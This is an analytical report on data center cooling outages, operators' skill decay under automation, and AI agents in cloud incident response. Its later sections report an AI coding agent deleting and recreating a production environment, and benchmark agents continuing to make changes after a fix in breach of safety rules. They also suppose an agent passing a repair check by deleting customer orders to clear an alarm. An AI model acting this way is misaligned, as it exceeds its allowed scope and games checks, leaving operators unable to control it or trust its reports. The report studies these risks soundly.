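The cooling failure at an Equinix data center in Singapore on October 14, 2023 began when a contractor's error sent an incorrect signal that closed the valves on the chilled water buffer tanks, according to Equinix's explanation in Nanyang Technological University's *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep*. The automatic controls followed the incorrect signal. Closing those valves can cut off the reserve of cold water meant to give staff time to respond.

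The building housed systems for the banks DBS and Citibank. Gutzy Asia's *810,000 transactions fail, 2.5 million payments uncompleted due to DBS and Citibank* (2023), citing a minister's statement to parliament, reported that the banks' digital services were disrupted from 2:54 p.m. until 4:47 a.m. the next day. Customers could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions, and an estimated 810,000 attempts to reach the banks' online services failed.

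Singapore's financial regulator requires banks to be able to restore critical systems within four hours, using backup data centers if necessary, according to Fintech News Singapore's *810,000 Failed Logins, 2.5M Transactions Affected by DBS and Citi's Service Disruption*. Full recovery took almost 14 hours, so the backups evidently didn't restore service in time. The regulator barred DBS for six months from making non-essential IT changes or buying new businesses, in response to five disruptions at the bank that year, not just the cooling failure.

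There appears to be no public account of when staff noticed the closed valves, how long they took to reopen them, or what Equinix changed afterwards. Staff might have found the fault quickly by checking the valves directly, but they could have spent a long time looking for a broken chiller if they saw only rising temperatures.

### Aurora, November 2025

An outage at CyrusOne's data center in Aurora, Illinois, during freezing weather stopped trading on CME's markets for more than ten hours. Operators sometimes drain cooling towers before a freeze because ice can damage them. CyrusOne said that on-site staff and contractors had overloaded the cooling system by not following the standard procedure for draining the towers, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025).

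CyrusOne later added backup cooling capacity at the site, Dey of Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. The extra capacity would help with many kinds of failure, but it doesn't directly address the reason the company gave for this one. Staff who can drain the wrong towers, or drain them at the wrong time, may be able to do the same to the added equipment.

No formal incident report has turned up to explain why people departed from the procedure, what alarms they received, or how they lowered the temperature. In its explanation, CyrusOne attributed the failure to the workers closest to the equipment but did not say whether the instructions were clear or whether anyone was supposed to check the work.

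### Portsmouth, June 2026

Several chillers failed at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, during a heatwave on June 24, 2026. Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust (2026) declared a critical incident that day and said engineers were already on site. The failures affected digital systems, operating theaters and scanners, and the hospital postponed some planned care.

The chillers were running again by the next day, but Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust said the equipment they served was cooling much more slowly than normal because of the exceptional heat. The incident ended on June 27, after repairs restored full cooling capacity. The statements don't cover why the chillers failed, what their controls did or what the hospital changed afterwards.

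The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), citing Data Center Dynamics, says the failure occurred at the hospital's on-site data center. The hospital mentioned digital infrastructure in its statements, but not a data center. The chillers probably served more than a computer room, since the operating theaters also became too warm.

A restarted plant needs spare capacity to bring temperatures back down, and on a very hot day it may have little.

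### How the responses compare

| Site | Role of automation | People and access | Procedures and practice | What restored cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Automatic restart failed on 13 chillers | Three people to reset chillers, with access to the roof | EOP used the wrong order, practice not stated | Server shutdown, then manual restarts |
| Netherlands, 2026 | Controller failed to restart the pumps | Staff could reach the pumps, number not stated | New procedures and drills planned afterwards | Staff switched the pumps to "hand" |
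| London (Google) | Not stated for cooling | Engineers could turn off servers, number not stated | Not stated | Repairs, with the servers off |
| Singapore | Valves followed a wrong signal | Not stated | Contractor made an error, practice not stated | Not stated |
| Aurora | Not stated | Staff and contractors on site, number not stated | Procedure existed, but people did not follow it | Not stated |
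| Portsmouth | Not stated | Engineers on site, number not stated | Not stated | Chiller repairs |

None of these operators has said publicly whether the people on duty had practiced for the failure they faced. That is a serious gap, because access and a written procedure help much less if someone is using them for the first time in an overheating building.

Automation helped most when it protected the servers, as in the two Dutch outages, and least when a power disturbance left the automatic controls unable to restart the cooling. In Sydney and in the Dutch outage of July 2026, people completed steps that automatic controls should have taken.

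Microsoft and Google both responded by strengthening the automation. This makes sense, since software can restart 13 chillers at once and three people can't. But staff will have fewer real occasions to restart a chiller, and the next failure the software can't handle may be less familiar.

The detailed reports also show how long engineers waited before they turned off servers:

| Time since the first fault or alert | Sydney | London (Google) | Netherlands, 2026 |
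|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers start powering down servers | 2 h 53 min | 3 h 32 min | About 2 h 36 min |
| Cooling works again | 3 h 31 min | 7 h 40 min | 4 h 41 min |
| Most or all services are back | About 14 h | About 22 h | About 15 h |

The delay is understandable, because turning off the servers guarantees an outage and the cooling might return before that becomes necessary. But waiting also lets heat build up in the water and the building, and in Sydney that heat stopped the last chillers from restarting. Shutting down less important work earlier might have kept the water cool enough to restart them.

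An operator can make this decision in advance, for example by setting a temperature at which staff or software must start turning off specified servers, regardless of what anyone expects the chillers to do. Google's plans after both of its outages seem to move toward this approach.

Restoring the services took much longer than restoring the cooling. In Sydney, the chillers were back after three and a half hours, but most services took another ten. Restoring cooling half an hour sooner may therefore spare customers much more than half an hour of downtime, if that avoids a shutdown.

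Staff actions caused or worsened the outages in Singapore, Aurora and London. In Singapore and Aurora, staff made the mistakes before the emergency began, and in London, Google made its mistake while rerouting network traffic. None of these mistakes involved poor manual control of a chiller. The closest case was in Sydney, where technicians lost two halls because of the order in which they restarted the chillers. They had no emergency operating procedure (EOP) that set the right priorities.

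### Has an AI cooling controller caused an outage?

No public account of these outages lists an AI cooling controller as a cause or includes whether the site used one. The "followup AIs" in Google's London report are action items, and outsiders can't tell whether the London building was under AI control.

These accounts don't contradict Vigilent's statement that its product has never caused an outage. But the lack of public reports of outages caused by AI control is weak evidence that it is safe, partly because so few data centers seem to use it.

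Suppose 2% of data centers were under direct AI control and had cooling outages at the same rate as the rest. The chance that none of ten randomly chosen outages came from an AI-controlled site would be 82%. If AI control tripled the outage rate, the chance would still be 55%. A sample of ten would reveal only a very large effect, such as a twentyfold increase, which would lower the chance to about 3%.

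Even that calculation assumes that the reports would mention the AI. Several of the accounts here are only a few sentences long, and contracts with vendors and customers may discourage operators from saying that their control software failed. Failures that the on-site rules caught in time would not appear in outage reports.

Reports also tend to name the event that started an outage and leave out decisions that made it more severe. In Sydney, the chillers would not restart once their water was too hot. Suppose an AI controller at another site runs the water warmer to save energy, which leaves technicians 30 minutes to restart the chillers instead of 40. If they arrived after 35 minutes, the incident report would probably give the voltage dip or the chillers as the cause, and might never mention the warmer setpoint.

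## What happens to operators' skills when they only supervise?

Under direct control, an AI adjusts the cooling plant every few minutes while technicians watch. The technicians may lose skills they no longer practice, which is called skill decay, and be less able to run the plant when a failure forces a manual takeover. This concern long predates AI control of data centers.

### Bainbridge's argument

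The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can make its operators' work harder. In her account, a designer who sees operators as unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer can't work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

Operators still have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill at the controls and enough knowledge to diagnose a fault. People keep both through regular use, which the automation has taken away. When they have to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so they have to take unusual actions under pressure and should be more skilled than average.

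Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because it accounts for more factors and works faster than they can. The controller that Luo and colleagues tested scores up to 100,000 combinations of settings in about a minute, so a supervisor can judge only whether the chosen settings look acceptable.

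Written procedures help less than they seem to because they can't cover every event. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Microsoft's technicians in Sydney faced this problem in 2023, when their emergency operating procedure (EOP) did not prioritize the chillers with the most heat.

Bainbridge concludes in *Ironies of Automation* that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because it gives operators the least practice. In a 2017 review that borrows her title, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper and argued that the problems remained unsolved.

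The paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements. It also assumes that routine work exercises the skills people need in an emergency. If routine and emergency work share few skills, automating the routine work does much less harm.

### Four ways supervision can weaken a team

When hands-on skill decays, operators lose much of their sense of when and how far to move a control. In studies Bainbridge describes, experienced operators brought a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one.

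Suppose a technician opens a chilled water valve by hand and the temperature takes three minutes to respond. Someone out of practice might open it further after one minute, overcool the hall, and then close it too far. They would also have trouble telling whether a strange reading came from a fault or from their last adjustment.

Second, operators who only supervise lose track of the plant's current state. People who control a process remember what they did recently and why, and what they expect next. A technician who started a second chiller at noon knows why it is running and that the load will rise at four. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

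Someone who takes over from a failed AI may not have that long. In the earlier example of a 1-megawatt room, the tank of cold water lasts about 11 minutes. The AI may also have left the plant in a state that staff have rarely seen.

Over-trust, or automation bias, is the tendency to believe an automated system over one's own judgment. Bainbridge expects operators to monitor automation poorly once it has worked well for a long time. In an Uptime Institute note, *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands*, Weinschenk (2026) adds that the bias can grow when an AI tool explains its output in words. The note cites a study in which pilots who trusted AI more were slower to override it, even when aircraft were at risk of collision.

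In a cooling plant, operators who trust the automated system too much would mainly be slow to take over from it. If a stuck sensor keeps reading 24°C (75°F), a technician may still believe the screen even after feeling hot air in the aisle.

Operators who join after the AI takes over may never learn to run the plant manually. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would lack their experience. She doubts that classroom teaching can replace that experience, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results.

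According to Weinschenk, some companies with AI tools already hire people from other industries and train them quickly for specific tasks, while a few experts handle the harder problems. The new staff then spend less time with the people who understand the whole site.

Turnover affects how quickly a team loses its experience. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Recruitment Survey 2025* found that junior facilities staff were in the shortest supply and had the highest turnover. *Almost a quarter of data center staff could retire* (Cawley, 2026) reports on retirements expected over the next decade. Suppose a site with twelve technicians replaces a quarter of them each year, and everyone is equally likely to leave. Five years after AI control begins, only about three of the twelve would have worked there before the change.

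In a chiller plant, newcomers' lack of experience would probably matter most. Fine control matters less because each chiller's own controller can usually hold its setpoint, and most of the manual work is separate steps, such as starting a machine or switching a pump to "hand". Operators might need half an hour to work out what state the plant is in, which is too long if a room overheats in minutes, but staff had more time than that in the outages with detailed timelines. A technician who never learned why a chiller might fail to start could be unable to find the cause even with hours to look.

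### How quickly do unused skills fade?

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports on how well people kept physical skills they had stopped using. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. On measures that combined the two, they lost half after about 11 months.

Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or about 0.96 over a year. If scores follow a normal distribution, an average trainee would score lower after a year than about 83% of newly trained people.

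These figures apply better to starting a chiller than to working out why it stopped. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the analysis, counts only skills that involve physical action, so being able to recite the steps of a procedure does not qualify.

Tatel also cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they were certified. Like first aid, an EOP is a short procedure that people learn and may not need for years.

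Technicians at AI-controlled sites still do some manual work, however. They may start and stop chillers for maintenance, which should slow the decay in their skills. The meta-analysis lists occasional chances to perform a skill as one possible influence on how quickly people lose it. Its averages also combine very different tasks, so 6.5 months is a reason to check technicians' skills within the first year, but not a precise deadline for retraining.

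### Airline pilots without their automation

Pilots have worked with extensive automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a full flight simulator. Each pilot flew with different amounts of automation, alongside a copilot who carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

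The pilots' ability to scan instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director, which displays steering instructions, turned off. Even so, when the pilots flew without these aids during arrival, they went off course on only one of 48 assignments. They had more trouble controlling speed in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing.

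The pilots did much worse on mental tasks. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they still knew how to operate the equipment, and 15 of the 16 tuned the radio beacon correctly. But they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon a landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant navigation error.

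"You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. Staff who take over a chiller plant have to do the same with its temperatures, flows and running machines.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that normally warns pilots about them:

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed it |
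|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| Wrong airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't check their other instruments. All five who failed to cross-check the altimeter strayed from their assigned altitude. Diagnosing the problem didn't always prevent errors either. In the airspeed test, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger a stall warning, and half of them triggered it at least four times. A data center technician who notices an unusual water temperature would also need to compare sensors before acting.

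Casner and colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking. With full automation, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with about 7% when they flew without the autopilot and flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Because the study had only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation also doesn't show that wandering thoughts caused the errors, because pilots who were weaker at navigation may have been less attentive.

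A larger weakness is that nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation. The errors are consistent with skill decay, but some pilots may never have been good at these tasks.

The pilots' well-preserved handling skills seem to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which people lost half their gains within about a year. The likely explanation is that the pilots had repeated these movements until they became automatic, and most still flew by hand at least sometimes. A technician who has started a chiller by hand five times has much less practice to rely on.

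### Doctors who work with AI

Medicine provides the closest thing to a before-and-after test of AI's effect on people's skills. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

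Chance is unlikely to explain a fall this large. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season could have contributed. Weinschenk calls this study "large-scale", and it did cover 1,443 procedures, but it included only 19 doctors.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after researchers removed it. The trial appeared the month before Weinschenk's note, which cites only the Polish result.

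| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| When the later ones took place | While doctors still used AI for other patients | After AI was removed |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one growth of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
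| Inexperienced doctors | Not studied | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

AI raised inexperienced doctors' detection rate to 39.5% while it was on, but their apparent gain afterward almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. This suggests that new technicians may not learn a plant just by watching an AI run it.

The two studies may not contradict each other. For experienced doctors, a drop of 11% to 24% in the odds of a detection would fit both studies' uncertainty ranges. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

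If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a data center. The Norwegian trial averaged each doctor's results over many colonoscopies after the AI was removed, which gave the doctors time to readjust. A technician whose cooling AI has just failed has to perform well immediately.

Neither study provides much evidence about restarting chillers, because detecting growths is a visual task that the doctors performed regularly throughout. Detecting growths is much more like a technician's inspection round, which involves looking for leaks and listening for worn bearings.

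Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline. Doctors may improve naturally over such a long period, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

### What is known about process plants and data centers

Process plants resemble chiller plants more than cockpits or clinics do, but there is little evidence from them. The studies Bainbridge describes compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, and we found no study that tested the same operators before and after automation.

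Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. This supports the idea that manual control keeps people's understanding of a system current, but it doesn't show how their skills change over the years.

Weinschenk relies on interviews with operators and studies from other industries, acknowledging that direct research on skill decay in data centers "remains limited." Managers told Uptime about staff who concentrated so hard on scanning QR codes during inspections that they missed visible fuel and coolant leaks, and batteries that were deforming and giving off odors.

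These accounts are worrying because some of these faults may barely affect sensor readings. They show that a digital checklist can narrow people's attention, though the staff may still have known what a leak looks like. This could also happen at a site with no AI control, since a QR code is not AI and doesn't control anything. Weinschenk's two case studies are even further from cooling, since both involve software engineers who acted on bad advice from an AI.

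If automation handled the easy faults while staff lost the skill to handle the hard ones, outages would become rarer but worse. Weinschenk says Uptime has observed this pattern over five years. However, Donnellan and colleagues found in 2026 that among operators that had outages, the share rating their worst one serious or severe had stayed at 10%, although outages were becoming more expensive. So few sites are known to be under AI control that either trend probably has other causes.

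There appear to be no published measurements of technicians' skills before and after their site adopted AI control. Evidence from other fields makes skill decay in data centers a reasonable prediction, but it hasn't been established. An operator could test it by timing the same technicians on a manual chiller restart before AI control begins and again a year later. Because the first test also gives technicians practice, the operator could run the same tests at sites that kept their old controls for comparison.

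### Reasons to expect less harm

Operators can also learn from AI. The new practices that Gamble and Gao described came from recommendations that Google's staff still applied by hand, but Dan Fuenffinger's remark about winter water suggests that operators can keep learning when the AI controls the cooling directly. In both cases, they learned how to save energy, which is a different skill from recovering a plant after a failure.

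Supervision also leaves more time for training and thinking. Bainbridge cites research by Johannsen and Rouse, who found that pilots using an autopilot planned more deeply during aircraft emergencies but less in unusual flying conditions. Pilots in Casner and colleagues' study used some of the attention that automation freed for unrelated thoughts. Data center staff will probably benefit from the extra time only if managers schedule training in it instead of reducing the team.

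Operators may try to keep up their skills without being asked. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless management was present. Data center staff don't get manual practice just by leaving AI mode, because the building management system (BMS) takes over. They would have to take equipment out of automatic control, which they would need planned drills to do safely.

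The case against AI is also weaker because the BMS took over much of the manual work long ago. At a typical site, staff were not starting chillers by hand every day before the AI arrived, so much of the skill that people fear losing to AI may already be gone. If so, AI is less to blame for the loss, but the staff are no better prepared.

Choosing setpoints is also a different skill from recovering a failed plant. An operator who spends years adjusting chilled water between 55°F and 57°F (13°C and 14°C) gets no practice at restarting a chiller that has shut itself down. AI control therefore probably causes little loss of hands-on skill beyond what the BMS has already caused.

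Staff who only supervise could lose some of their knowledge of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge observes that manual operators notice abnormal behavior in the readings they use for control, though they may miss it in other readings. A technician who lowers the water temperature by one degree and sees a chiller take twice as long as usual to respond learns that something is wrong with it. When the AI makes that change, the records may contain the same information, but nobody has a reason to check them.

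## How are AI agents changing incident response in cloud software?

AI cooling controllers adjust a plant that is working normally and leave most failures to people. Cloud companies have started using AI agents to respond to software failures. These agents are language models that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. They work alongside site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep large software services running and respond to failures. There is more evidence about these agents than about AI in cooling plants because researchers can reproduce software failures on test systems.

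### The work of an incident

Suppose an online shop's checkout starts failing at 3 a.m. and dozens of alarms go off. The on-call engineer first has to decide whether the problem is real and which alarms share a cause. The engineer then tries to limit the damage, perhaps by sending customers to a copy of the service in another region. To diagnose the fault, the engineer compares error messages, response times and recent changes until one explanation fits. The engineer might then repair it by restoring the previous version of the code, and has to make sure the checkout keeps working. Later, the team reviews what happened and changes its software or procedures.

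Many failures come from a company's own changes. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents. Undoing a recent change is therefore one of the first remedies to consider.

### What agents do and what needs approval

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, an alarm or support ticket can start an investigation automatically. The agent first checks whether the new alarm belongs to an investigation from roughly the last 20 minutes. It then reads performance data, logs and recent code changes, identifies a likely cause and proposes a plan to fix it.

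The agent could not carry out such plans until August 25, 2026, when AWS added new actions. Those that change anything are off by default, according to AWS's *What's new*. AWS says the agent shows the exact operation and how to reverse it, and "nothing runs until you approve".

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested whether an AI agent could fix two staged faults. In the first, a missing firewall rule cut an application off from its database. The agent produced a plan but could not carry it out because AWS had not included the required operation in its list of supported actions. In the second, a network route was missing. After Takayama pressed "Approve", the agent added the route and restored the service. The agent will not delete databases, servers or other resources, even if an operator approves.

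Microsoft says its Azure SRE Agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. Customers choose between Review mode, which resembles advisory mode in a cooling plant, and Autonomous mode, which resembles direct control.

| Action | AWS Ops Agent | Azure, Review mode | Azure, Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and settings | No approval | No approval | No approval |
| Restart a service | Approval each time | Approval by an administrator | No approval |
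| Delete a resource | Refused | Approval by an administrator | No approval |

The Azure columns apply only if the customer has already given the agent permission to reach the resource. Review mode covers only changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email without asking for approval.

Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review mode for production incidents, but incident response plans default to Autonomous. A customer who overlooks that setting could have an agent changing live systems without approval. Microsoft also suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of fix that staff consistently approve. A few weeks will show how the agent handles common faults, but rare faults may not occur in that time.

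### How well agents find the cause

Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. The simplest benchmarks test only diagnosis, using data recorded during past failures. OpenRCA has 335 such cases, and an agent gets a point for a case only if every part of its answer is correct. LLM Stats lists only one model's OpenRCA score, 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models.

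IBM's ITBench originally tested agents on diagnosing and repairing live test systems. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reports that the best agents resolved 11.4% of the site reliability engineering problems. A later version, *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026), uses 59 recorded failures and tests only diagnosis. The leading models scored below 50% when it launched in May.

Newer results are considerably better. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary language models on 90 failures from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA and ITBench. The models received the data and could investigate it freely. These simple setups named a correct cause first in 65% to 77% of cases with three mid-priced models, and in 74% to 87% with the best-performing models.

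Agents that researchers designed specifically for diagnosis scored only 16% to 53% with the same mid-priced models. Many of them follow fixed procedures, and one could not read a system's logs unless the procedure it had selected included that step. In one of the 90 cases, a shop's cart service had logged 609 refused connections to the inventory service, up from 43 before the failure. A simple setup found those log lines and correctly identified the inventory service as the cause.

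### How well agents repair the fault

A repair is harder to score than a diagnosis. In AIOpsLab, a benchmark of 48 tasks on live test systems, a repair passes if every service is running afterward. In ITBench, a repair passes if the alarm clears. An agent might pass such a check by deleting a backlog of customer orders to clear the alarm.

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) use stricter tests in *Incident-Arena*. They break a working application, such as an online shop or a business accounting system, and give the agent an hour to fix it. Afterward, they send traffic for three more minutes and measure errors and delays. They also restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and check that the agent changed nothing outside the scope of the task. The best model passed 64.3% of the time. With only 20 tasks and three attempts at each, that score could be off by 12 points or more.

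Agents usually started well, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but 41% of those attempts failed. About half of these failures occurred because the agent stopped before the service had recovered. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, often by continuing to make changes after the fix. Giving the models more time to reason more than doubled the cost and raised the pass rate by about five percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

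Tian and colleagues inject about 60 faults in an hour, so roughly six are active at once, and activate the agent every two minutes. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It matched 78% of the faults with the right alarms and located 49%, but repaired only 2%. No method repaired more than 2.4%. With one of the two models, four methods increased disruption to users by a quarter to a half compared with doing nothing.

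That test probably understates what current agents can do, because each fault disappeared after four to twelve minutes whether or not anyone had fixed it, and the researchers used two inexpensive models. Tian and colleagues cite a best repair rate of 78.5% on SREGym, an easier benchmark with one fault at a time.

| Benchmark | Problems | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 recorded failures | Every part of the cause is right | 34.9%, one older model |
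| ITBench-AA | 59 recorded failures | Right components named | Under 50% in May 2026 |
| Bi and colleagues | 90 recorded failures | First answer is a correct cause | Up to 87% |
| AIOpsLab | 48 tasks, live test systems | For repairs, all services running | No recent score found |
| SREGym | 90 live tasks | Fault gone, system healthy | Up to 78.5% for repairs |
| Incident-Arena | 20 live tasks | Repair lasts and harms nothing else | 64.3% |
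| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults per run | Partial credit for each stage | 41.3 out of 100 |

Few benchmarks measure human performance. Fu and colleagues cite one that does, in which database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

Field results are scarcer and come mostly from vendors. AWS reports that engineers at WGU, an online university, used the agent to resolve a service disruption in 28 minutes, compared with an estimated two hours without it. This is a single incident that AWS chose to publish, and the two-hour figure is a guess. A fairer measure would compare all of a team's incidents before and after it adopted the agent, including those the agent got wrong.

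### When AWS's automation could not repair itself

The AWS outage of October 2025 began with ordinary automation rather than an AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives an unusually full account. Many other AWS services depend on the DynamoDB database, which they find by looking up its numerical address in DNS.

One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new lists of addresses for DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the latest list into DNS. AWS ran three copies so the system would keep working if one failed.

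Late on October 19, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had installed a much newer list and begun deleting old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one, which the second Enactor then deleted as out of date. As a result, DynamoDB's main address no longer pointed to any servers. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped all three Enactors from installing another list, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

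| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address disappeared. |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers traced the outage to DNS. |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes restored key internal tools. |
| 2:25 a.m. | The DNS records were complete again. |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the server-management system. |
| 5:28 a.m. | That system had regained contact with all its servers. |
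| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turned off an automatic failover that was removing healthy equipment from service. |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers could start new virtual servers normally. |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main disruptions ended. |

Repairing the original fault took 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage lasted 14 and a half hours. While DynamoDB was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost track of many of them. It then tried to re-register them all at once, fell behind, and kept adding failed attempts to its queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before one worked.

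Most of the later interventions slowed automation down or switched it off. Engineers had to understand what each automatic system was designed to do and why its normal behavior was now making things worse. Afterward, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them, and began building tests of how the server-management system recovers.

During the outage, customers could not open support cases for almost three hours because a faulty account system blocked legitimate users. AWS Ops Agent now uses support cases to bring in AWS's own engineers, so a similar failure could cut the agent off from its human backup. Another form of this circular dependence delayed Facebook's recovery in 2021.

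### Did an AI agent cause an AWS interruption?

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had contributed to an AWS interruption the previous December. Amazon published a rebuttal the same day. The press version here comes from The Decoder and The Standard, and Amazon's from Amazon:

| | Financial Times, as others reported it | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
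| What it affected | A system that customers used | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer's misconfigured access |
| Other AWS outages | At least one more involving AI tools | "Entirely false" |

The two accounts of the December event are mostly consistent. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". A repost of the original article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the engineer did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that this engineer had "broader permissions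 than expected".

If the press account is accurate, the deletion would not have happened without both the agent's choice and the excessive access, so "user error" is an incomplete explanation. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment. Its remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production systems, would guard against a bad decision by either a person or an agent.

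A second dispute followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that none involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Human approval did not help because the person trusted the advice. A facilities team could make the same mistake if an assistant based its instructions on a procedure for a chiller that the site had since replaced.

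No company is known to have publicly attributed a later outage in 2026 to an incident-response agent. This may be weak evidence that no agent caused one, because Amazon gave both of these accounts only after press reports.

### What happens to the engineers' skills

Engineers learn how services depend on one another by tracing faults through them. If they only read and approve an agent's conclusion, they may not learn how to find the answer themselves. That matters most in incidents such as AWS's server-management failure, where nobody had written down what to do.

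Microsoft claims that within a month its agent "ramps new team members from their first on-call shift". Newcomers may well resolve more incidents with the agent's help, but that doesn't show they could manage without it, as with the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial.

Agents can also give engineers knowledge they would otherwise lack. At WGU, the agent found the explanation in internal documentation the team had not discovered. How well prepared the team is next time depends on whether its members study the explanation or leave it in the agent's memory.

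No published study appears to have tested on-call engineers before and after they began using an incident agent. A company could run such a study with the kind of test system that Fu and colleagues built. Half its engineers could handle incidents with the agent for six months and half without it, and then all of them could repair the same new faults unaided.

Software teams already practice with game days, in which they deliberately cause a failure in a live system and respond to it. Facebook ran drills like this before its 2021 outage. If agents handle the routine incidents, engineers will have to get more of their practice from game days, with the agent switched off for at least some of them. AWS's planned recovery tests will exercise the software, but they won't necessarily give engineers any practice.

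### Where the comparison with cooling breaks down

Software engineers can often undo a change. If a new version of a checkout service fails, they can restore the old one remotely in minutes and investigate later. But when a pump's bearing seizes, someone has to replace the part or start a spare pump. An agent can't replace the part, and it can start the spare only if the spare is already connected and responds to remote commands.

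Mistakes are also easier to contain in software. An agent can try a repair on a copy of the service first, and researchers can run thousands of trials on identical copies, as Fu and colleagues did. A cooling team usually has only one plant, and although it can rehearse decisions on a digital twin, technicians can't get hands-on experience with faults such as a stuck valve that way.

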